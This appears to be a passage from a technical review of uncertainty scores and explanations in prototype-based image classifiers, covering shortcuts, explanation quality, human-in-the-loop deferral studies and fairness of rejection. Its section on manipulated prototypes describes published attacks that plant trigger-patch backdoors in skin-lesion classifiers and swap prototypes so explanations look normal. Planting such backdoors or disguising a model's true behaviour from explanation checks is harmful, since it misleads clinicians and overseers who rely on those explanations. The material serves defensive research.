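Simple distance scores did better than PROTON for the wide-field camera when they could use labelled familiar images. The nearest-neighbour distance reached 70.8% and the Mahalanobis distance 68.6%, against PROTON's 66.3%. Das and colleagues say PROTON matches these scores and stress that it needs no labels, which is an advantage for a clinic without any. But a clinic that has trained its own prototype classifier already has labelled images, so it could use the simpler distances.

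Prototypes built from unlabelled test images can also include unfamiliar ones. PROTON excludes images with a low class probability, but wide-field images often have a high one, so some can enter the average and make later ones look familiar. When only 10% of the incoming images were familiar, the AUROC for wide-field images fell to 50.9%, barely better than guessing.

The wide-field images also show why novelty detection and classification error need separate tests. A wide-field photograph of a diabetic eye is unfamiliar to the classifier, but "diabetic retinopathy" is still the right answer. Das and colleagues suggest retaking such photographs with a suitable camera. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier misclassifies wide-field images, which an AUROC for novelty does not measure.

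## Checking whether a low-uncertainty explanation is a good one

When $U_A$ and $U_E$ are both low, the input lies well inside one class's cluster in the latent space. The explanation may still be a bad one. Before relying on the prototypes, a user would want to know three things:

- whether the model is sure which prototypes represent the input
- whether those prototypes reflect what the model used to reach its prediction
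- whether someone who knows the subject would accept them as a reason for it

The scores measure only the model's uncertainty. The distances shown to the user also determine the class, but they don't show which features the model used. Each distance is a single number computed from the whole image, so the user has to guess from the pictures which features made it small. That guess can be wrong even if every expert would make the same one.

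### A shortcut with low scores throughout

Suppose a hospital trains Prob-PSENN on photographs of skin lesions. Its doctors had placed a ruler beside any lesion that worried them, and in the training data every malignant lesion has a ruler and no benign one does. The ruler has no effect on the disease, but it separates the classes perfectly.

Suppose also that the encoder turns each photograph into two numbers. The first measures how visible the ruler is, and averages 6 with a ruler and 0 without one. The second measures how irregular the lesion looks, and averages 1 for malignant lesions and 0 for benign ones. Both have a standard deviation of 1 around these averages, and the prototypes follow the same distributions as the images.

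| Photograph | Code | Prediction | $U_A$ | $U_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with a ruler | (6, 1) | malignant (right) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Benign, without a ruler | (0, 0) | benign (right) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Benign, with a ruler | (6, 0) | malignant (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Malignant, without a ruler | (0, 1) | benign (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Total entropy is below 0.01 bits in every row, and about 61% of ordinary training photographs have a $U_E$ above 0.39. All four predictions would therefore pass any sensible threshold, including the one that classifies a malignant lesion as benign.

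The shortcut stays hidden as long as new photographs come from the same doctors. The model is right, and the user sees malignant lesions beside a malignant lesion, a comparison a dermatologist would approve of. A calibration set from the same hospital would not help, because its photographs have the same rulers. The reconstruction loss would not help either, because it makes the encoder keep details of the lesion but does not control how much they affect the distance.

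Changing the image reveals the shortcut, but someone has to suspect the ruler first. If they erase it from the first photograph, the photograph's code moves from (6, 1) to (0, 1) and the prediction changes to "benign", although the lesion is the same.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, measured a shortcut of this kind in ProtoPNet. They chose half of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed those species' training photographs as JPEGs, which left artefacts that people barely see. Three ProtoPNets with different encoders classified between 80% and 82% of test images correctly when the test images of the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when no test images were compressed.

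The photographs of the other species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss in accuracy came from the species that had been compressed in training. If those species made up half of the test images, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The displayed explanations did not show that compression was the cause. The networks matched compressed images of birds to prototypes in ways that looked sensible, but the similarity dropped sharply for uncompressed copies that looked the same.

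We can only infer how $U_E$ would behave here. It should be low for the compressed photographs, because they resemble the training images in the features the encoder uses. For an uncompressed copy, it would rise only if the code were far from every class. If the code were instead close to those of the uncompressed species, both scores could stay low, as they do for the malignant lesion without a ruler.

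Hoffmann and colleagues largely removed the problem by compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% on the partly compressed test set and 76% to 78% on the original one. The similarities also became more stable, though not completely. As with the ruler, the researchers could fix the problem only because they knew about the shortcut.

Even without a shortcut, users may not know what a similarity score measures. *This looks like what?* (2025), a paper on open problems with prototype models, asks whether a high score reflects a match in colour, shape, or neither. It suggests having a vision-language model describe the match in words, such as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring". But the description would come from a different model and might not give the classifier's reason. A more reliable option is to change the image's colour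 and check whether the prototype still responds. The paper also suggests learning separate prototypes for colour, shape and texture.

$U_A$ and $U_E$ use the same latent distances, so neither could be expected to notice a match that people cannot see.

### Learning to reject bad explanations

Since low uncertainty does not guarantee a good explanation, another approach is to predict explanation quality directly. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should withhold a prediction it cannot explain well, even if the prediction is probably right. Its method, REX, trains a second classifier to recognise bad explanations.

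REX works with feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The method has four steps.

1. Collect explanations and have people label each as good or bad. They can also mark individual features whose numbers look wrong.
2. Measure each explanation's faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is high if changing the features marked as relevant alters the prediction and changing the others does not. Stability is high if running the explanation method again gives similar numbers.
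3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the attribution numbers and these two measurements.
4. Withhold both the prediction and the explanation when the classifier's quality score falls below a threshold.

Stradiotti and colleagues chose football for a test with real people. They trained a model on 21,337 shots from the top divisions of England, Spain, Germany and France to estimate the chance that a shot becomes a goal. Its five features were the distance to goal, the angle between the ball and the posts, two measures of the goalkeeper's position, and the distance to the nearest defender. They then used KernelSHAP, a standard attribution method, to explain the model's predictions for 1,050 shots from the Italian top division.

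Five people rated each explanation. The 175 participants, all recruited as people who watch and play football, each saw 30 shots. For every shot, they saw a diagram of the players, the predicted chance of a goal, and an arrow for each feature. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the prediction and, separately, with the explanation. An explanation counted as "low-quality" if its average rating was below 3.

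Before the analysis, the researchers excluded 26 participants, including those who failed attention checks or gave every explanation the same rating. They also dropped explanations that raters strongly disagreed about, leaving 718 of the 1,050. The table shows how well each method separated the high-quality explanations from the low-quality ones.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | distance from the shot to the nearest training shots | 0.39 |
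| Prediction confidence | margin between the two class probabilities | 0.46 |
| Explanation novelty | distance from the explanation to the nearest training explanations | 0.49 |
| PASTA, adapted | a model of human ratings, applied to the attributions | 0.53 |
| REX | attributions, faithfulness and stability, with human labels | 0.64 |

REX was significantly better than the other methods, but 0.64 is a modest score. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out the third of the explanations that people disagreed about.

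The result for input novelty is more surprising because it is worse than guessing. The shots that least resembled the training data tended to have better explanations. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.61, close to REX, but nobody could have known to reverse it without the ratings. Perhaps unusual shots, such as those from very close range, are easier to explain, but the study did not test this.

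Stradiotti and colleagues found a similar reversal in one of five further tests that used simulated human labels. For a model that detects whether someone is asleep from brain recordings, prediction confidence had an AUROC of 0.24, so the more confident predictions usually had the worse explanations. REX scored 0.77 on that dataset and between 0.67 and 0.99 across all five. These results probably overstate REX's performance, because the simulated labels counted an explanation as bad if it was among the least faithful or least stable, and REX received measurements of both as inputs.

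The football study's closest measure to $U_E$ is input novelty, which also measures distance from familiar examples. Prediction confidence is close to total entropy, and the study has no direct counterpart to $U_A$. The results suggest that novelty may not predict what people think of an explanation, but they don't show how $U_E$ would do. The study did not test prototypes, and a list of five numbers about a shot is very different from a row of pictures. Novelty might work better for prototypes, since a distant prototype usually looks like a poor match.

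A version of REX for prototypes would need people to rate displays that show prototypes beside the input. It could learn from those ratings together with the distances, $U_A$ and $U_E$. Paying participants £3 each for the football ratings cost about £525, but ratings from radiologists would cost far more. Stradiotti and colleagues argue that experts in high-stakes work have to check the machine's decisions anyway, so labels should be available.

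Human labels alone would not reveal the model's reliance on the ruler, because dermatologists would rate the explanation highly. REX could detect it only with a faithfulness measurement that covered the ruler. For prototypes, this measurement would involve hiding parts of the image and checking whether the distances change.

### Whether the displayed prototypes settle the prediction

A prototype explanation can also mislead by leaving out things the model used. ProtoPNet usually shows only the best-matching prototypes, often ten, though it may have learned two thousand. The display is sufficient, in the sense used earlier, only if those matches guarantee the predicted class.

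Using the counting method described earlier, which they developed, Soria and colleagues found that predictions needed more than ten prototypes on average for every dataset except MNIST, which needed 8.8. They concluded that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for their models are misleading. The averages do not quite prove this, because correct predictions on cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, and ten may have been enough for many of them.

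In the version based on the triangle inequality, an explanation's size is the number of distances it uses between individual image regions and prototypes. Explanations needed an average of 671 distances for correctly classified birds, but all 98,000 for misclassified birds, one for each combination of 49 image regions and 2,000 prototypes. An explanation with 98,000 distances guarantees the model's prediction but is too long for anyone to read.

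The problem is not limited to ProtoPNet. In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues counted how many of the best-matching prototypes were needed in several designs, including their ProtoPNet with round Gaussians.

| Model | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |

Giving each prototype a Gaussian did not reliably shorten the explanations. The Gaussian model needed fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet for pets and birds but more for flowers. PIP-Net's average for birds was low partly because most of its prototypes have no weight for most classes. Explanation lengths also varied widely. For birds, the standard deviation was 211 for the Gaussian model and 38 for PIP-Net, about twice the average in each case, so a few very long explanations probably account for much of the total.

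In Prob-PSENN, the gap between the display and the prediction arises instead because the prediction averages over all the draws, while the user sees only the closest few prototypes. In the one-dimensional example with classes centred on 0 and 4, the model gives an input at 1 a probability of about 90% for class A. With 1,000 draws, the closest prototype of class A typically lies about 0.002 from the input, and the closest of class B about 0.1. Both would look almost identical to the input, so the user could not tell from the pictures why A is so much more likely.

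$U_A$ should help here because it uses all the sampled distances. Its value of 0.32 for this input indicates that the two classes are not equally good matches. In ProtoPNet-style models, a score like $U_A$ might also be higher for predictions that need long explanations, since the score and the explanation length both depend on the margin between the predicted class and the others. This is an inference, and the link would be loose, because a prediction can have a wide margin and still depend on hundreds of weak matches that the display omits. $U_E$ measures only how typical the distance is, so there is no reason to expect it to detect an omission.

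### Highlighted patches that mislead or move

Part-based models also show where a prototype matched, usually by drawing a box on the photograph. The code for the boxed region can depend on pixels well outside it, because the encoder mixes information from neighbouring pixels at every layer. The box can therefore mislead users, who naturally assume that the evidence is inside it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the box contains all the evidence for a match. They took the prototype that matched a bird photograph most strongly and searched for small changes, only to pixels outside the box, that would weaken the match. If the box contained all the evidence, no such change could have any effect. In one of their examples the match weakened by 75%, and in another the box moved.

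Of the four models tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most measures, and TesNet, which compares directions instead of distances, was the least vulnerable. To reduce the effect, Sacha and colleagues passed each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalised any difference in the match. Combined with random masking of the training images, this made the explanations of all four models more robust, but the extra pass lengthened training by about 40%.

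A badly placed box can also make a sound model look biased. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) examined how ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, draw their patches. The boxes were so imprecise that a model could seem to rely on the background when it was using the bird. More faithful methods, which trace the match back to individual pixels, reduced this false impression.

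Neither $U_A$ nor $U_E$ can be expected to detect a misplaced box, because both start from the code and contain no record of which pixels produced it. Prob-PSENN avoids this error because it compares whole images and draws no box, but users then have to work out for themselves which part of the digit mattered. MGProto displays patches, so its explanations may have this problem.

Noise that people cannot see can also change where a prototype matches. Hoffmann and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, choosing the noise to make a prototype match an absurd location. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but matched the stomach even more strongly after they added the noise. The noisy images in their examples were still classified correctly, so the prediction would not have alerted a user.

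To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes for each one. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one prototype moved.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy | Photographs with a moved prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | with adversarial noise | 56.3% | 34.0% |
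| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | with adversarial noise | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Training on deliberately chosen noise made the explanations much harder to change, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, which few users would accept.

Random noise is a milder and more realistic test. According to *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), stability under small changes matters because images from different sources have slightly different characteristics. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) measures this with a stability score, the percentage of cases in which a prototype still matches the same part of the object in a noisy copy of the image.

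Shin, Bae and colleagues (2026) designed *PINet* to raise this score. During training, PINet runs a blank image through the encoder alongside each real one. A mask taken from the real image gives the encoder the object's approximate location, so the blank image produces vague features of the object, similar to those of a noisy photograph. PINet learns a second set of prototypes from these vague features. Extra losses pull the two sets of prototypes together and penalise differences between the vague and the real features.

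On bird photographs, PINet's stability score was between 73.6 and 77.9 across six encoders, while ProtoPNet's was between 53.8 and 68.1. Random noise also reduced PINet's accuracy less. With a ResNet-34 encoder, PINet's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.4%, and ProtoPNet's from 79.2% to 69.4%. Shin and colleagues achieved these clear improvements without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training caused.

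But a score of 75 still means that one prototype match in four moved to another part of the bird. The gains were smaller with vision transformers, a newer type of encoder, which scored only 61.4 and 66.9 for stability. The tests used random noise, so they don't show whether PINet would resist noise chosen to mislead it, as in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues. A high stability score also doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a prototype that always matched the ruler would get a perfect score.

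PINet calls its second set of prototypes "uncertain" but does not report an uncertainty score to the user. $U_A$ and $U_E$ do not measure stability. Each draw in Prob-PSENN changes the prototypes but not the encoded image, so the spread of distances does not measure what a slightly different image would produce. $U_E$ might rise if noise pushed the encoded image away from its class, but in the example of the head and the stomach, the noise made the match stronger, so a score based on distance would probably have fallen.

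A more direct check would be to compute the scores for several noisy copies of the same image. If $U_E$ jumped from 0.3 to 0.9 between copies that look the same, the explanation would be fragile regardless of its average score. This check requires one encoder run per copy.

### Manipulated prototypes

Someone with access to a model can make its explanations worthless without making its predictions much worse. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed this in *Birds look like cars* with ProtoViT, a part-based model that uses a vision transformer. They replaced every prototype in trained bird classifiers with the most similar patch they could find in photographs of cars, then adjusted the final weights to suit the new prototypes.

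| Encoder | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

The best model lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and almost matched the 85.8% published for the original ProtoViT. The smallest model lost 6.7 points, which a careful operator would probably notice. Choosing similar patches was important, since accuracy was between 68.6% and 77.1% when the researchers simply trained the models with car photographs as the source of prototypes.

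The manipulated explanations are absurd, but some make a kind of sense. One model identified a small seabird, the least auklet, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Others matched blue birds with blue cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people readily find reasons why two patches look alike, which would make subtler substitutions hard to spot. For example, replacing the prototypes with birds of species missing from the training data lowered the best model's accuracy only to 85.6%.

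Because $U_E$ is a rank, it could miss such a substitution in Prob-PSENN. A manipulation that increases an image's distance and the reference distances together can leave their order unchanged. For example, if an attacker shifts every prototype by 10 in a latent direction in which neither the images nor the prototypes vary, every squared distance grows by 100. The class probabilities, $U_A$ and $U_E$ do not change, although the decoder may now produce an image that doesn't look like any digit.

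The operator can detect this attack by comparing new images with reference distances saved before it, because nearly every image will then have a $U_E$ close to 1. This fails if the attacker can also replace the saved distances.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They trained the models to switch their prediction when a small patch appeared in one corner of the image, while keeping the explanation close to that of the image without the patch. In the most successful case, the patch changed 91% of predictions, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The measured change in the explanation was only slightly larger for images with the patch than for those without it.

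In a second version, the attacker lets the explanation change too, so that the model shows misleading evidence for its new answer and draws attention away from the mark. Both versions require control over training. The attacks were less successful with other encoders and with bone X-rays, and some lowered accuracy by up to five points.

Prob-PSENN's design should block the version of the attack that preserves the explanation. PIP-Net has learned weights between its prototypes and its classes, so tiny changes in the matches can produce a different answer. Prob-PSENN's final layer is fixed, so its prediction changes only if the distances change. But an attacker could train the encoder to send marked images to the centre of the wrong class. The user would then see typical prototypes of that class, with $U_A$ and $U_E$ both low, as for the benign lesion with a ruler. These are inferences from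 the formulas, since Baniecki and Biecek attacked other models, and Vadillo and colleagues designed their scores to measure uncertainty rather than detect tampering.

Models with labelled concepts may be harder to manipulate. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features that people have labelled in the training data, such as "blue wing", and then uses them to predict the class. An attacker cannot replace "blue wing" with a car door unnoticed, because anyone can compare the named feature with the photograph. Baniecki and Biecek expect backdoors to be easier to discover in such models for the same reason, but they did not test this. The protection also requires concept labels, which prototype models were designed not to need.

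## Showing the flags to people and checking who is affected

A rejected case usually goes to a person, and the outcome depends on what that person sees. The earlier deferral calculations used a fixed expert accuracy, such as 70%, regardless of what was on the screen, but in experiments people's accuracy changes with the message they are shown. A display can hide the rejected prediction, show it with a warning, show only prototypes of the rival class, or explain whether the case is ambiguous or novel.

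### Hiding the prediction

An early test used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had a model decide whether each photograph contained an animal and defer to people when they were likely to do better. Each of 198 people recruited online judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. The table gives their accuracy. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

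| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its answer. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder. Showing the predictions did harm because wrong ones influenced people more than right ones. Without a deferral notice, seeing a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

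The researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time. If the two effects stayed the same, showing predictions would help whenever the model was right on more than 63% of deferred cases. Prob-PSENN was right on about 56% of the Fashion-MNIST images that scored above 0.99 for novelty, and on about 79% of the next 833. By this rough measure, a system using it should hide its predictions for the first group and show them for the second. But Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise.

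A larger and more recent study found a drawback to hiding predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and a model scored each condition separately. Everyone began with three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw every prediction, while the other saw some predictions replaced with the message "the model defers to you".

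The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated among those who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
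| Patients left untreated among those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so a change in the clinicians' behaviour over the survey could also have contributed.

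Prior experience with decision-support tools may help. Withholding raised the rate of missed treatments by 2 points among clinicians who had used such a tool before and by 13 points among those who had not. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

A digit classifier chooses one class, so it either hides its whole answer or hides nothing, as in the wildlife study. A system that checks a scan for several conditions could cause the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. Requiring an answer for every condition would not be enough to prevent this problem, because their survey already required one.

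In the earlier deferral calculation, sending 919 images to an expert with 70% accuracy prevented about 124 errors. If a deferral notice lowered the expert's accuracy by 7 points, as it appeared to do here, deferral would prevent only about 60 errors. The 7-point drop was not statistically significant, but an estimate of expert accuracy should still come from people who see the real deferral message.

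### Showing prototypes to people

If the prediction stays on the screen, seeing its prototypes may lead people to accept it even when it is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 online studies of 50 people each, covering four types of explanation. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and the prototypes behind the model's prediction, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was right.

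With ProtoPNet, people believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, they believed 66.0% and 62.8%. The explanations therefore gave people little help in finding errors. At these rates, if a ProtoPNet is right 80% of the time, the predictions people believe would be right about 85% of the time. In a group of flagged cases with 56% accuracy, the predictions people believe would be right only about 63% of the time.

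In a second task, people saw explanations for four classes side by side and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The task included only images the model had classified correctly, so people may find it harder on flagged cases.

Davoodi and colleagues criticised the study for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, hiding the model's similarity values, and drawing rectangles that could cover more than the matching region. They ran their own online experiments with six part-based models and pictures of birds, cars, cats and dogs. Participants compared pairs of examples and could accept both or neither.

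The prototypes were acceptable in 52% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. But people judged the prototype and the matching region of the new image to be similar in only 32% to 43% of cases. A prototype can therefore show a clear bird's head and still be matched to a region that looks different to the user.

People were much better at guessing which class the model had chosen. They guessed correctly 96% of the time for ProtoPNet, but only 49% for ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes. The test left out images for which the model's answer would have changed if it had used only the ten strongest prototypes. Following a model's reasoning is also easier than checking it, since a person can count the matches for each class without knowing whether any of them is valid.

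Tests with professionals are rare. In their review of medical prototype models, Le and colleagues found only two studies that had tested the explanations with people. One involved only a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images first without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both the estimates and part-prototype explanations.

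The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the model's estimates and 14.3 with the explanations. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting every estimate. They had not trained to estimate age by eye.

The clinicians differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Some did worse with explanations than with estimates alone, and nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. Explanations also made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own answers, but did not significantly change their error, their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

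No published study appears to have tested scores from prototype distributions with users. The studies above used fixed prototypes, and none showed users scores like $U_A$ or $U_E$.

### Warnings, reasons and counterarguments

A warning keeps the prediction visible but marks it as doubtful. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), Wang, Duell and colleagues gave five medical experts nine pictures of blood cells, each with a predicted cell type and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the experts did not necessarily ignore warnings. A visible score will not protect people from confident errors, such as the 7 without a top stroke.

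The experts then saw an explanation showing which parts of the picture had made the model uncertain. The method scores each part by multiplying a decoder's error in reproducing it by its importance to the prediction. After seeing the explanation, the experts became more confident in right predictions and less confident in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty scores. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low scores, and confidence rose in four responses. The study had only five experts and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the explanation or a second look changed their confidence.

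Prob-PSENN's decoder could produce a similar map. For the barred 7, the map might highlight the bar, which the decoder has not learned to draw. A specific reason can also suggest what to do next. For a lung cancer prediction, the same method traced most of the uncertainty to a yes-or-no entry for smoking, and an oncologist said they would need to know how much the patient smoked.

The reason for a flag can also be as simple as "ambiguous" or "novel". In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue that people need both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty, though they did not test this with users. Their example is a military analyst using a classifier that recognises vehicles. If the explanation shows that the classifier relied on camouflage, the analyst can discount its answer. If the camouflage is new to the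 classifier, the explanation may itself be meaningless, and only a novelty warning would help.

The two messages could read "This could be a 4 or a 9" and "The system has no good example of this shape", alongside the displays in the earlier decision table. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study with expert users, supports this kind of wording, recommending simple, example-based messages tied to an action. But the message must give the right reason, and $U_E$ can make an ambiguous digit look novel.

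Showing only the counterarguments, to make people question the model, can promote the less likely answer. If the choice is between a 4 and a 9 and the model slightly favours 4, for example, people would see only 9s. They may be especially easy to sway in doubtful cases. Bondi and colleagues found that seeing a prediction increased agreement with it by 11.6 points when people were unsure and 4.5 when they were confident. Showing both classes without marking the model's choice avoids favouring either one, but nobody seems to have tested this display or the one with only counterarguments.

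*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with a design that would suit this test. Each participant gets an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation, and sees cases where the AI is right or wrong and certain or uncertain. A version for prototype-based flags could compare the displays above on ambiguous and novel images, and include another group that works without AI. It should mainly measure the accuracy of people's final decisions, since Nicolson and colleagues found that confidence can rise without a clear gain in accuracy.

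### How rejection can widen gaps between groups

A display that helps on average can still leave some people worse off if the model flags the wrong cases for them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested rejecting predictions with low class probability, using five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases. But on a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell for the group that started with the lowest accuracy.

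The reason is how confident the model is when it is wrong. A case's margin is the model's confidence, counted as negative if the prediction is wrong. Rejecting cases with confidence below 1 removes every case with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins follow $\mathcal{N}(1.5, 1)$ in group A, which has 900 people, and $\mathcal{N}(-0.25, 1)$ in group B, which has 100.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
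|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 93% | 40% | 88% |
| Share rejected | 30% | 67% | 34% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 99% | 32% | 96% |

Group B has more rejections and lower accuracy on the remaining cases, even though the overall figures look good. Its margins centre below zero, so its very confident predictions are even more likely to be wrong than the rest. Group B makes up only a tenth of the population but has 23 of the roughly 28 errors that remain after rejection. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric, roughly bell-shaped margins, rejection raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

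The accuracy gap between groups can widen even when every group improves. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

Shortcuts like the ruler in the skin-lesion example can produce these confident errors. In one of the five datasets, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Many patients with fluid already had a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead. It would then miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

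Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Rejection then improved accuracy for every group, but this training requires group labels, which are not always available.

They did not test distance scores, which can cause a different problem. If a group supplied few training images, its members may lie farther from the prototypes and get more novelty flags. Calibration does not prevent this, because it controls only the average false-alarm rate. An average of 5% could mean 4% for a group that makes up 90% of users and 14% for everyone else. Calibrating each group separately would equalise the false-alarm rates but not the error rates among accepted cases.

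Unequal flags can also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines credit and criminal-justice decisions under the United Kingdom's Equality Act. If a system withholds uncertain predictions, people in groups with little training data may wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual officials. This could count as indirect discrimination unless the system's operator can justify it. Sargeant and colleagues consider a yellow warning flag legally safer, because everyone goes through the same process and the official still sees the prediction.

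This advice can conflict with the wildlife study, in which people were more accurate without the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues also acknowledge that warnings could make outcomes less fair, because an official might use the flag as a reason to overrule an uncertain but favourable prediction. They cite evidence that most such overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups already better off.

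### What to record after deployment

A tested display and a calibrated threshold can both stop working when the users or the inputs change. For each case, the operator should save the scores, the reason for any flag, the model's answer (even if the screen hid it), the message shown, and the person's decision. If the person overrules the model, their reason is also worth recording. The operator can then compare the following measures across groups.

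| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate for each reason | novelty flags rise in one group | a new camera, or too few training images of that group |
| Model's error rate on accepted cases | errors rise but flags do not | a shortcut that no longer works |
| Model's error rate on rejected cases | the hidden answers are mostly right | a threshold that is too strict |
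| Expert's error rate on rejected cases | missed findings rise | a misleading message, or fatigue |

Missed findings and false alarms need to be counted separately, because a single accuracy figure would have hidden the rise in missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports rejection rates by group for a model that predicts whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. When the model withheld 20% of its predictions overall, it withheld 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions. Comparing the model's error rates on the withheld predictions across age groups would help check this explanation.

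Small groups need a larger share of the random sample of accepted cases sent for review. If reviewers check 50 accepted cases from a group and find five errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Broad categories can also hide problems in smaller ones, such as older women among all women. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing rejection methods for this and warns that rejection by confidence affects small subgroups most.

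Some errors never become visible. If a bank refuses a loan, it cannot learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank's records can show how often it flagged and refused applicants from each group, but not how many of those refusals were mistakes.
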